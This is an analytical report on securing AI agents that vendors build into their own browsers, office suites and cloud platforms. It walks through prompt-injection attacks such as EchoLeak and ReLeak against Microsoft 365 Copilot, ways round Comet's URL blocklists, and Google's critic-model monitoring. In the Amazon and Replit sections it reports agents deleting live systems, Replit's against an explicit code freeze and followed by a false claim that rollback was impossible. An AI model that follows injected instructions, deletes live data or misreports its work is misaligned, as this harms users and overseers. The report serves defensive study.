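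An assistant that browses on someone's behalf can't work within the limits browsers place on scripts. Parker's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025), Google's account of its design, gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. The same-origin policy stops a script from carrying data between the two sites but lets the user do it, so the browser has to give the agent nearly the same access as the user, including to the accounts the user is logged in to. Google also connected Gemini to local files, screenshots, the camera and the microphone to handle more complex tasks.

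Wang and colleagues point out that this lets the agent bypass the same-origin policy. The agent can read private information on one site, keep it in its history, and write it on another site. The browser's check doesn't block this because no script crosses from one origin to the other.

### The same web app, with more power in the side panel

The language model behind a browser assistant runs on the vendor's servers, so a component in the browser has to receive and carry out its commands. In Chrome, that component took its commands from the Gemini web app. Anyone can open this app in an ordinary tab, where it has the same privileges as any other website, but Chrome gave it special privileges when loading it from the same address in the side panel.

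Unit 42 found that an extension could alter the copy of the Gemini web app in the panel, a vulnerability listed as CVE-2026-0628. The user must first install a malicious extension with basic permissions, including declarativeNetRequest, which ad blockers use to stop unwanted requests. When the user clicks the Gemini button, Chrome loads the web app into the panel. The extension tampers with that traffic to insert its own code, which then runs with the panel's powers.

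Chrome deliberately allows an extension to alter the Gemini app in a tab, because altering websites is what many extensions are for, and an attacker gains nothing special by it. In the panel, the same alteration let Unit 42's extension:

- turn on the camera and microphone without asking the user;
- read files and folders on the computer;
- take screenshots of any tab showing an encrypted website;
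- display a fake page in the panel, which users would take for part of Chrome.

The user had to do nothing after installing the extension except click the Gemini button.

As with Explorer, the weakness was that other code could get in, rather than anything in the vendor's own code. Chrome trusted the panel's contents because of where they came from, and the extension changed them on the way. NVD's *CVE-2026-0628 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes the flaw to insufficient policy enforcement in WebView, a component that displays web content inside another program. GCVE classes it as a missing authorisation check. Even with the flaw in place, a consent prompt for the camera would have helped, since the user could have wondered why Gemini was requesting access and refused.

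Unit 42 reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and Google released a fix in early January 2026. Google rated its severity "High", and the US cybersecurity agency CISA scored it 8.8 out of 10. CISA had recorded no exploitation by 8 January. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells a competing browser that the report recommends, but Google reproduced the attack. Getting the extension onto the victim's machine is easier than it sounds, because criminals can use extensions people have already installed. Unit 42 has seen them buy or hijack legitimate extensions and then send every user a malicious update.

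In September 2026, the security firm Forever Security reported that one extension with two common permissions could take over the trusted page in Chrome, Comet, Microsoft's Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome (The Hacker News, *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon*, 2026). Claude in Chrome is an extension made by the AI company Anthropic, so it is a third-party agent. In Comet, the attackers could read local files, take screenshots, list the user's browsing history and direct the agent. In Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, they could direct the agent but could not access files, the camera or screenshots. Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw, which had a severity score of only 4.2, in July.

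These were demonstrations, and the findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude rest on Forever Security's own account, although the firm lists bounties for all five products, from $7,000 each for Chrome and Comet down to $600 for Claude. Edge's assistant is a first-party agent, like Chrome's, but taking it over did not give an attacker access to the files or the camera. What an attacker gained depended on the powers the vendor had given the trusted page, and vendors chose differently for fairly similar products.

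### Comet's hidden extensions

Perplexity built Comet on Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is based on, and built the assistant from extensions. *Perplexity Comet*, an analysis by Zenity Labs, a security firm's research arm, describes three of them. One carries out the agent's clicks and typing, one manages tabs and the assistant's side panel, and the third only supplies files for the interface. They aren't in Chrome's public extension store, and they update from Perplexity's servers.

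In November 2025 the security company SquareX published *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*, which described two extensions bundled with Comet, one for the agent's actions and one for analytics. SquareX reported that Comet installed both without asking, left them off the page where users manage their extensions and gave users no way to disable them. It also found that the agent's extension could run any command on the computer through a special function in Comet's support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. Browsers are normally designed to prevent this, because a web page that can run commands can do whatever the user can.

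Only pages on Perplexity's domain could communicate with the two extensions. To show what would happen if an attacker got past that restriction, SquareX's researchers manually replaced the analytics extension with a malicious one that had the same identifier. The malicious extension inserted a script into a Perplexity page, the page passed a command to the agent's extension, and the agent's extension started the WannaCry ransomware.

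Perplexity called this "fake security research", as SecurityWeek reported in *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*. A spokesperson said the attack would work only if someone was persuaded to load malware manually, or if a Perplexity employee with access to the live system replaced the real extension with a malicious one. Perplexity also denied that Comet acted without consent, saying users had to agree to install a local MCP connection and then confirm each command it issued. SquareX said it had sent Perplexity a bug report on 4 November and heard nothing, while Perplexity said it couldn't open the report and its requests for access went unanswered.

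SquareX conceded that its demonstration needed user interaction, but replied that the purpose was to show how much the function allowed. Other routes would need less interaction, such as exploiting a flaw in Perplexity's website to run a script there, or compromising Perplexity's suppliers. SquareX's researchers said they never saw a permission request and that the ransomware ran as soon as they reopened Comet. Perplexity meanwhile added measures to block the demonstrated method, "out of an abundance of caution", and SquareX welcomed them.

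SquareX showed that a page on Perplexity's domain could be used to run commands on the user's computer, and that software posing as a bundled extension could exploit this. It didn't show that an outsider could do so without the user's help. Perplexity was right about this limitation, which matters because someone who can persuade a user to load malware often has easier ways to do harm. SquareX also had a commercial interest in raising the alarm, since it sells browser security and advertises its product on the page that describes the attack.

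The dispute over consent is harder to settle. Both accounts could be true if Comet's interface asks the user before calling the function, because an attacker who called the function directly would bypass the prompt. The prompt would then exist only in the interface, and the host would not be mediating the request at all.

Perplexity's point about its employees resembles the general argument that a vendor already controls its system. Perplexity updates Comet from its own servers, so anyone who took over those servers could presumably send malicious code to every user, with or without this function. But flaws that let an attacker run a script on a website are much more common than compromised update systems, and the function would have turned such a flaw into control of the computer. The attack that Forever Security reported in 2026 also weakens Perplexity's case, because it didn't require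 the involvement of a Perplexity employee. The victim had to install an extension, which used permissions that an ad blocker might have to insert its own code into the trusted Perplexity page and could then read any file on the computer.

### Limits written into the agent's own software

Zenity Labs found functions in Comet labelled "Hard Boundary" that stop the agent from opening the browser's settings and password manager, or files on the computer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, rated Comet's autonomy the highest of any product it covered. It found no documented containment for Comet beyond defences against prompt injection, and no third-party safety testing.

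Comet has repeatedly failed to keep its agent from exposing a user's local files. In March 2026 Zenity disclosed an attack that hid instructions in a calendar invitation. When a user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent ended up sending local files to the attacker. Perplexity then blocked addresses that begin with "file", the prefix for documents on the computer. According to Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, the company's researchers got around the block by putting "view-source:" in front of the address, and later by adding ".pdf" or ".html" after a hash sign at the end.

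Code enforces limits predictably, but a list of forbidden addresses fails when someone finds another way to write one of them. These checks also sat inside the extension that carries out the agent's actions, so anyone who took over the extension could bypass them. A browser that never gave the extension access to files would not need to recognise every way of writing a file's address.

### Google's checks on its own browsing agent

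Google began more cautiously when it let Gemini click and type in Chrome. Parker, of the Chrome security team, set out the design on 8 December 2025, while the flaw in the side panel was still unfixed. Google trains the main model on known attacks and steers it towards the user's instructions and away from a web page's. Parker nevertheless describes the model as "inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection", and the rest of the design assumes that it will sometimes do what an attacker wants.

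A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the main model proposes. It receives only a description of the action, not the web page's text, so an attacker can't give it instructions directly. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic vetoes it and the main model has to plan again. After repeated failures, the main model can hand control back to the user.

Chrome also limits which sites the agent may use for each task. In the full design, one list holds the sites the agent may only read, and another holds those where it may also click and type. If a page on a read-only site contains an advertisement from an unrelated site, Chrome doesn't send the advertisement to the model. The first version had only the list of sites where the agent may both read and act, because Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks.

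Code and models share the work in this design:

| Limit | What makes the decision | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Review of each proposed action | A second model | A vetoed action never reaches the browser |
| Moving to a site not yet on the task's list | A variant of that model | Chrome adds the site or stops the agent going there |
| Web addresses that the model composes | A fixed rule in code | Chrome allows only known, public addresses |
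| Banking, medical and similar sites | A fixed list in code | The user has to confirm |
| Signing in with a saved password | The user | Chrome signs in, and the model has no direct access to the password |
| Purchases, payments and messages | Largely a model's judgement of what is sensitive | The agent tries to stop and ask the user |
| Hidden instructions in a page | A model trained to detect them | Chrome blocks actions based on that page |

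Chrome's code can reliably keep the agent off a site that isn't on the list, but a model helps to decide what goes on the list. If that model wrongly accepts a site as relevant, the code will let the agent in. Isolation also leaves the critic with less information than the model it supervises. If the user wants a T-shirt, the critic will probably approve a click on "Add to cart" even when the page has steered the agent to the wrong shirt. The rules for banking sites and for addresses composed by the model don't depend on judgement in the moment, but they cover only dangers that Google's engineers could specify beforehand.

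Google clearly doesn't exempt its own agent from distrust, and it places restrictions on the agent that the user doesn't face. The design carefully guards against a misled model, but it covers only the actions that the model proposes. Chrome still trusted any code that loaded in the side panel. In the attack on the panel, the intruder's code used the camera and files directly, so the critic would have had nothing to review.

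### Later tests

Zenity presented attacks on five browser agents at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, and two of the attacks affected Gemini in Chrome. One used localhost, the address a computer uses to reach programs running on itself. Developers' tools often trust any request from that address. Chrome tried to keep the agent away from localhost pages, but Zenity reports that its researchers quickly bypassed the block. They then had Gemini take control of the machine through a Jupyter notebook, a tool that runs code typed into a web page.

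The other attack planted false entries in the browser's history, which Gemini later treated as facts about the user. The agent ended up deleting live servers from the victim's Amazon cloud account. As with Safari's list of permitted sites, the browser could not identify who had written the entries.

The examples from Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, are single successes. They show that Google's limits can be beaten, but not how often an attempt works. Zenity told Google and the other vendors before publishing. Some issued fixes, and others said the behaviour was intended, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. In the conference abstract *PleaseFix*, Zenity's co-founder Bargury (2026) similarly calls the agents' extra powers "design choices, not vulnerabilities" and describes safety training of the model as the vendors' main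 protection. The claim about safety training is unfair to Chrome's design on paper, though the localhost attack suggests that some of Chrome's firmer limits had gaps too.

Wang and colleagues measured how often attacks work on Comet and four other browser agents, but not on Gemini in Chrome. In their test, the agent first handled private information on one page, such as an order or an email. It then did an unrelated job on a second page, where an attacker had planted instructions to post that information. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent wrote out exactly the data the attacker wanted. They ran Comet with three models and used instructions written by hand, without automatic tuning. Comet leaked the data in 87 of 90 runs when the second page was a Google Form, and in 45 of 90 when it was the chat service Discord. The attacker needed only to place a plausible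 paragraph on a page the agent would read, and didn't need to know Comet's code. Newer models may resist these attacks better.

Wang and colleagues then built SOPGuard, which labels everything the agent reads with the origin it came from and carries those labels over to whatever the agent writes based on it. If the agent is about to enter labelled data on a page from a different origin, the browser stops and prompts the user for approval. This defence doesn't rely on a model to recognise an attack. In the open-source browser BrowserOS, it cut the leaks in their test to zero and added between 2% and 6% to the running time, so checking a built-in agent can slow it only slightly. How often the user is interrupted depends on the job, since a user who wants the agent to carry an address from an email to a delivery form will have to approve it.

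### What an extension could not be given

Comet is evidence that a browsing agent doesn't need built-in browser privileges for most of its work. Its agent is an extension, and it reads pages, opens tabs, clicks and fills in forms largely through functions that Chromium offers to any extension. Claude in Chrome, which Google didn't build, does similar work. The damage on the computer itself came from the remaining powers, which are access to the camera, the microphone and local files, and the ability to run commands. Browsers already have ways to grant most of these. A website can request the camera and receive a file that the user selects, and Chrome lets an extension exchange messages with a separate program that someone has installed for the purpose. An assistant could go through the same steps, with some extra clicks for the user.

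An assistant built as an extension can still be unsafe. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude's Chrome extension allowed 'any' other plugin to hijack victims* describes how another extension could hijack Claude in Chrome. Anthropic added checks for extensions running in a "standard" mode, but the security firm LayerX told SecurityWeek that an attacker could avoid them by switching to a "privileged" mode, without the user being asked. Zenity also took over Claude in Chrome with a malicious email, then used it to share the victim's entire Google Drive and seize accounts on Slack and X. None of this required access to the camera or local files. An agent that can act on every site where its user is logged in is dangerous even with an extension's ordinary permissions, so even a well-checked extension would need narrower permissions set for each task, which Google is attempting for Gemini.

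Those narrower limits must come from the browser, because only the browser can withhold part of a page from an agent or show a confirmation that the agent can't click. But the browser can do this for another developer's agent too. It can also protect that agent from other extensions, and such protection is the best reason to build an assistant into the browser. Chrome now protects Gemini's panel from extensions that may freely alter an ordinary website, but a rival's assistant that takes its instructions from an ordinary website lacks that protection. Google could offer it to other developers' assistants without giving them access to the camera or the user's files.

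## Microsoft 365 Copilot: a genuine assistant misled by an email

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, the research arm of the company Aim Security, reported that an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office suite, leak an employee's private data by sending that employee an email. Browser assistants run on the user's computer, where an extension or a malicious program can interfere with them, but Copilot does most of its work on Microsoft's servers, which also store the mail and documents it uses. Microsoft wrote the assistant, the mail system, the file storage and the permission checks between them, so if a vendor's control of its system ever makes checks on its own agent pointless, it should have done so here.

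### How Copilot reaches mail and files

Copilot searches an organisation's data before it answers a question about work. It uses Microsoft Graph, the common interface to the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Microsoft also builds an index that represents content as vectors, or lists of numbers, so the search can match passages by meaning as well as by keyword. Copilot combines the passages it finds with the question, and the model writes an answer from both.

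According to Microsoft, the search uses the same access controls as other Microsoft 365 services and returns only what the signed-in employee is allowed to open. So Copilot is still subject to some permission checks, since the host checks whether the employee has the right to read each item.

Microsoft exempts Copilot from an approval step that other companies' agents must go through. The developer of a third-party agent registers it with Microsoft and lists the permissions it needs, such as reading the user's mail. The user or an administrator then has to approve the list, depending on the permission and the organisation's settings. Administrators also decide which agents their organisation allows and can review what each may access, according to Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*, a summary of guidance that Microsoft updated in August 2026. Copilot has no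 permission list to approve. Once an administrator gives an employee a licence, Copilot can search whatever the employee can. Administrators can narrow this, mostly by marking material that Copilot must leave out.

### EchoLeak, stage by stage

Ravia (2025) explains Aim Labs' EchoLeak attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The attacker needed only the victim's email address and could send the message from any account. Microsoft had several defences, and the researchers bypassed each one.

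The email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft had trained to detect prompt injection. The researchers worded their instructions as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned Copilot or AI, and the classifier let the message through. Ravia considers such emails inherently hard to detect because their instructions could plausibly be for a person.

Copilot would then retrieve the email only if it seemed relevant to a question, so the researchers wrote a long message with sections on common office subjects, such as leave and onboarding, and repeated the instructions in each. When an employee asked about one of these subjects, Copilot could add part of the email to the text given to the model, alongside internal documents, even if the employee had never opened the email. The access check allowed this because employees may read their own mail. Reddy and Gujral (2025),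 in *EchoLeak*, count this as a failure of least privilege because Copilot mixed an outsider's text with internal material that the outsider had no right to see.

The model followed the instructions to find the most sensitive information in its text and put it into a web address in its answer. Ravia compares the email to a program with few rights that gets a more privileged program to open files for it. Copilot was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

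The attacker still had to get the data out of the organisation. Copilot could not send emails by itself, and a filter removed links to outside websites from its answers. But the filter missed a less common way of writing links, so an attacker could receive the data if the employee clicked one. To remove the need for a click, the researchers had Copilot include an image in its answer. A browser fetches images automatically, and each request sends a server the image's full address, including any data hidden in it.

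Another defence was the page's Content Security Policy, which lists the places from which a browser may load images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but Microsoft's own services were, including a Teams service that would fetch any outside address on request. The browser requested the image through this service, which forwarded the request and the stolen data in it to the attacker's server. The employee would have seen a broken image at most. Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, but the email also contained an instruction not to mention the email.

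Nobody had altered Microsoft's code, so Copilot, the mail system and Teams would each have passed a signature check. The attack depended on fairly ordinary software flaws in the link filter and the Teams service, but no data would have leaked through them if the model had not first followed a stranger's instructions.

Microsoft rated the vulnerability, CVE-2025-32711, as critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10. It scored 7.5 in the US government's vulnerability database, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs published the attack on 11 June. Microsoft said no customers had been affected, and neither company knew of any real attack.

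### The leaks that followed

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a predecessor to EchoLeak, a flaw from February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the victim's inbox and hide what it found in a link, using characters the victim couldn't see. The attack worked only if the victim clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, six months before Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, which needed no click.

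Further attacks followed the repair of EchoLeak. In June 2026 the security company Varonis described SearchLeak, an attack that could steal emails, security codes and files after one click (Expert Insights, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*, 2026). SearchLeak combined prompt injection with two familiar kinds of web flaw. The Next Web saw this as part of a pattern in which prompt injection makes old web vulnerabilities dangerous again.

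On 3 December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more attacks that needed no click. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presented them as a sequel. All three began with an email that the victim never had to open, and each got the data out by a different route:

- Copilot put the data into the address of an image, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetched the image from the attacker's server.
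- Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the data in it. Microsoft's servers later processed the file in the background and followed the link.
- Copilot ran code that sent the data directly to an outside server. The code ran in a sandbox that was supposed to have no network connection.

Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that in the file attack the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. Microsoft had guaranteed in its documentation that the sandbox allowed no traffic in or out. It rated the sandbox flaw 8.6 and fixed it on 17 September, then fixed the other two flaws in November. Cato knew of no affected customers. It complained that "too little progress has been made", Faisal (2026) reported in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. Cato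 sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in making that complaint, but Microsoft did repair all three flaws.

### How often injected instructions work

ReLeak shows that an outsider's email could still direct Copilot in the summer of 2026, after Microsoft had changed its defences. It does not give a success rate, because a researcher needs only one working email to show this. Wang and colleagues did measure success rates in their browser test in 2026, but Comet's high leak rates can't be applied to Copilot, which has different filters and may have a different model.

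A much lower rate would still be a problem for an assistant that reads email, because an attacker can try many inboxes at once. If a model follows an injected instruction only one time in a thousand, and 5,000 employees' assistants retrieve the message, an average of five would leak something. An email that fails on one employee's assistant will often fail on the next, but the attacker can vary the wording, which no longer takes much human effort. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test emails, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt.

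Vendors should use training and filters to lower the rate of successful attacks, since this stops careless attackers and makes the others work harder. However, a rate measured on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of how well the assistant will resist an attacker who keeps trying until something works.

### What Microsoft's control did not cover

The argument that the vendor already controls the system is right about Microsoft itself. Microsoft stores its customers' mail and could read most of it without Copilot, so a check on Copilot does little to protect a customer from Microsoft. But the attacker in EchoLeak was a stranger who controlled nothing in Microsoft 365 except the words of one message. The stranger could reach the employee's files because Copilot had access to them and could be made to follow instructions in the message. Microsoft's classifier, link filter and image policy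 were all there to stop this kind of attacker, so the company evidently didn't think its control of the system made them unnecessary.

Microsoft's ownership of so many services helped the attack. The policy on images allowed a long list of addresses, most of them Microsoft's own, so Microsoft had in effect exempted its own services from a rule against sending data to outsiders. The researchers searched that list for a service that would pass data on. The list that Ravia published in 2025 also included Bing. Repairing the Teams route left Bing and other services exempt, and SearchLeak and ReLeak both used Bing in 2026.

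Microsoft's control did make the repair easier, because the company could protect every customer at once by fixing its own servers, without waiting for each customer to install an update. But it also left customers dependent on Microsoft. As far as Aim Labs knew, administrators had no setting that would have prevented EchoLeak. If only the vendor can restrict an agent, customers have no other protection when the vendor's restrictions fail.

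### The confidentiality rule that failed

Customers also have their own reasons for restricting Copilot. An organisation can label emails and documents as confidential and set a rule that stops Copilot from processing them, even when the employee who asks is allowed to read them. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows such a rule working as intended. Its author sent a confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose its content.

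In early 2026 the rule failed for some emails. An error in Microsoft's code caused Copilot Chat to process confidential messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders and summarise them for users. Customers first reported this on 21 January, Microsoft issued a service notice on 3 February, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February.

This was a failed check, not an attack. Nobody sent a malicious email or misled the model, and Microsoft reported no leak to outsiders. The users had written the messages themselves. Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see", as TahawulTech's *Error sees Microsoft Copilot gain access to confidential emails* reported. It conceded that Copilot should have excluded protected content, according to Briefly's *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot*.

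The incident is evidence that a vendor's checks on its own agent need outside testing, although we can't infer from it how easily an outsider can mislead Copilot. Sent Items is an obvious place to find confidential mail, and Office 365 IT Pros wondered why Microsoft's tests hadn't covered it. Exempting Copilot from the checks would not have solved this problem, since it would then have summarised the confidential mail in every folder.

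### The employee could read it too

Microsoft's statement about the confidentiality fault also suggests the strongest objection to relying on permission mediation. In EchoLeak, Copilot opened only what the employee could open. If Microsoft had required the same consent and approval for Copilot as for a third-party agent, an administrator would have granted it access to the user's mail and files, because an office assistant is of little use without them, and the attack would still have worked.

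A third-party agent has failed in the same way. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a research function, Deep Research, that users can connect to their Gmail accounts. In an attack called ShadowLeak, an email with visually hidden instructions made Deep Research look up sensitive messages and then visit a web address that contained their contents. The user had openly granted it access by connecting the account. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the request came from the agent's own servers, so an organisation's monitoring of its computers and browsers could miss it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

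So the objection is correct about permission to read. Mediation of that kind could have reduced the damage, for example by keeping Copilot out of the personnel files while it answered a question about leave, but Copilot would still have had access to some private data. The objection fails if it is meant to cover every kind of check. In EchoLeak, the host checked each step separately and found nothing wrong, because the employee could read both the email and the internal file, and the browser could load an image from Teams. No check accounted for the fact that text from a stranger had determined where the file's contents would go.

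### Following the data

Security engineers call this kind of check information-flow control. The host attaches two labels to every piece of data, one for who may see it and one for who may have influenced it. When a program combines several pieces, the result takes the strictest label of each kind. An internal file is private and trusted, while a stranger's email is untrusted. An answer the model writes from both is private and untrusted, whatever the model did with them.

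The host can then apply fixed rules to anything that would leave the organisation. For example, one rule could stop private data from going to an outside address without the user's approval, and another could stop untrusted text from choosing the address. Either rule would have stopped the image request in EchoLeak if the host had also applied it to Teams. The employee could still have read the answer, because both rules allow the host to show private data to someone entitled to see it. The rules also work even if nobody recognises the email as an attack.

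Wang and colleagues' SOPGuard, which labels data by website, is a version of this for browsers. Christodorescu and colleagues describe two related designs, CaMeL and FIDES, in which the agent first writes a short program for the task. Before anything runs, ordinary software can then analyse where the program would send data. This works only if the agent's tools have clear meanings, such as "search the mailbox", so the approach suits office work better than clicking around a screen. These designs would still need a rule about images, since EchoLeak would have worked even under a harmless plan to "show the user the answer".

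Reddy and Gujral recommend a simpler limit, under which Copilot would answer from internal sources by default and use outside emails only when the user asked for them. That would have kept Copilot from using the attacker's message to answer a question about leave, but it would not protect someone who asks for a summary of today's mail, much of which comes from outsiders. Reddy and Gujral combine this limit with strict limits on outgoing requests and a prompt before Copilot contacts an outside address. They ran no experiments, so it is uncertain how well the combination would work in Copilot.

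ReLeak shows that such limits have to extend beyond Copilot itself. If Copilot saves private data in a document, the label has to stay with the document, and the service that processes it minutes later has to apply the same rules. The code sandbox also needs a network block that works. Microsoft is best placed to do this because it runs Copilot, the storage, Bing and the sandbox. A rival that connects its agent to Microsoft 365 can label data inside its own product, but it can't make Microsoft's background services enforce those labels.

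The main drawback of the labels is that many answers will be marked untrusted, because nearly every mailbox contains text from outsiders. If the rules require approval for every reply to a customer, employees will start approving without reading. Microsoft could reduce the number of prompts by not requiring approval for routine actions, such as a reply to the sender that contains nothing from other private sources. Labels also don't prevent false answers. A stranger's email could lead Copilot to give an employee the wrong bank details for a supplier, and no private data would have to leave the company before the employee paid the bill.

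## Amazon, Replit and OpenAI: agents inside their developer's own systems

Agents at Amazon, Replit and OpenAI did damage while working on jobs that staff or customers had given them. No attacker was involved, whereas the attacks on Copilot all needed an outsider to write an email. Each company had built its agent and ran the computers the agent worked on, so it could have restricted the agent as tightly as it liked.

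When an agent does harm in this way, it may have had more access than the job needed, misread its instructions, or acted against a restriction. Clearer instructions can prevent a misreading, but they won't stop an agent that acts against a clear restriction. Narrower access limits the damage whatever the cause.

### Kiro and the deleted environment

Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, writes software and can change running systems. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, sells such tools to customers and uses them in-house. Gizmodo reported that Amazon had steered its engineers towards Kiro and away from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

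In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro change a service that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the whole setup that the service ran on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter gave this account to the Financial Times, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises it. The service was AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. The interruption was very small for a cloud outage and affected one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. Amazon said that computing, storage and databases kept running and that no customer had asked about the problem.

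The Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them that person's permissions. AWS normally required a second person to approve such a change, but the engineers in this case didn't need that approval.

On this account, Kiro's requests carried an engineer's authority, and AWS allowed them because the engineer's role allowed them. The permission check worked, and AWS had not exempted Kiro from it the way Windows 7 exempted Paint, but the check could not apply a stricter rule to Kiro than to the engineer. NIST advises giving each agent its own identifier and entitlements to address this problem.

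Letting an agent inherit an operator's permissions is risky because companies often give people more access than they expect them to use. An engineer who can delete a live service will rarely do so to fix a minor fault, knowing that customers depend on it and that colleagues will ask questions. The permission system relies on that restraint, but its rules don't include it. Kiro inherited the engineer's access with no guarantee that it would show the same restraint.

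### User error or AI error?

In a February 2026 rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, because any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, and that Kiro by default requests authorisation before it acts.

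Most of Amazon's account is compatible with the Financial Times' report. The newspaper's sources said Kiro proposed the deletion, and Amazon said a badly configured role allowed it. Cost Explorer would not have gone down without both. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same error, but pointed out that an agent made this one.

Amazon's claim of "coincidence" is the weakest part of its reply, because it gave no figures to show that an engineer doing the job by hand was about as likely to delete the environment. Kiro's default of requesting authorisation doesn't settle the matter either, since presumably somebody had turned the requests off or approved the deletion. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that the requests were off.

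The two sides do disagree about where a second incident happened. The newspaper linked it to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

AWS responded to the December interruption with staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. Peer review is compatible with the claim of user error, since a second reviewer can catch a careless engineer as well as a careless agent, though The Decoder saw some tension between the two. The Stack questioned whether Amazon meant production access for an agent. That matters because a reviewer who approves access at the start of a job may never see the command that deletes something two hours later.

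Excessive permissions are the only cause that both accounts support. A misread instruction is possible, but nobody has published what the engineers asked Kiro to do. Nothing suggests that Kiro acted against a restriction. Giving the agent a separate role, without permission to delete a live environment, would have prevented the interruption. Requiring a second person to approve the deletion itself would probably have prevented it too.

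A third-party agent has failed in much the same way. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website and lost the live site, including a database with years of course material. A setup mistake on a new laptop had made the live system look like duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support and blamed himself for letting the agent make and carry out the changes from start to finish. Unlike Claude Code, Kiro came from the company that ran the cloud, but both agents did their damage because they were able to delete a live system.

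Checks on agents also miss some failures that involve AI. In March 2026 Amazon reviewed several outages of its shopping site. According to CNBC, an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but the reference was removed before the review meeting. Amazon said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed bad advice the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. Restricting the tool's access would not have helped, because a person made the change, but a colleague's review might have.

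### Replit's code freeze

Replit runs a platform where people build and host software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. Nine days and more than 100 hours into the project, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

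Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", during which the agent was supposed to change nothing. SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters. Tom's Hardware quotes a directive allowing "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back the database. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself. SaaStr called the false answer deception, but also noted that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so missing information could explain the answer equally well.

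Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the company's agent had deleted production data while working in development, and said this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Press coverage emphasized the agent's statement that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. That statement is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the data, because a model generates such an explanation afterwards, in reply to a user who demands one.

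Unlike Kiro, Replit's agent acted against an explicit restriction. It's hard to blame the wording, although after so many hours of conversation the warnings may have had little influence on the model's next step. But the freeze was only text in a chat, and SaaStr reported that Replit's architecture had no way to enforce one. It also reported that the agent used the same database for experiments and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. So the agent's permissions were also excessive, and they allowed it to delete the database when it disobeyed the instruction.

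### Two databases instead of one

Within three days, Masad announced that Replit would separate development from production, improve its tools for restoring earlier versions, and add a mode that let users plan with the agent without letting it change anything. The separation began as a beta feature, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, and Replit said it would move existing apps to the new setup automatically.

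Replit now documents that its agent can edit the development database but not the production one. To look at live data, the agent normally uses a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. The user can edit live records by hand after switching editing on. When the user publishes a new version of the app, Replit applies any changes to the database's structure, such as new or removed columns. It first flags changes that could destroy data, offers a test on a copy, and waits for the user's approval.

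Replit therefore denies its own agent a power on its platform that it gives to the user. The restriction rarely interrupts the user, because the agent can still experiment freely on the development database and the user has to decide only when a change is about to reach the live one. This is a better way to avoid constant prompts than exempting the agent from checks.

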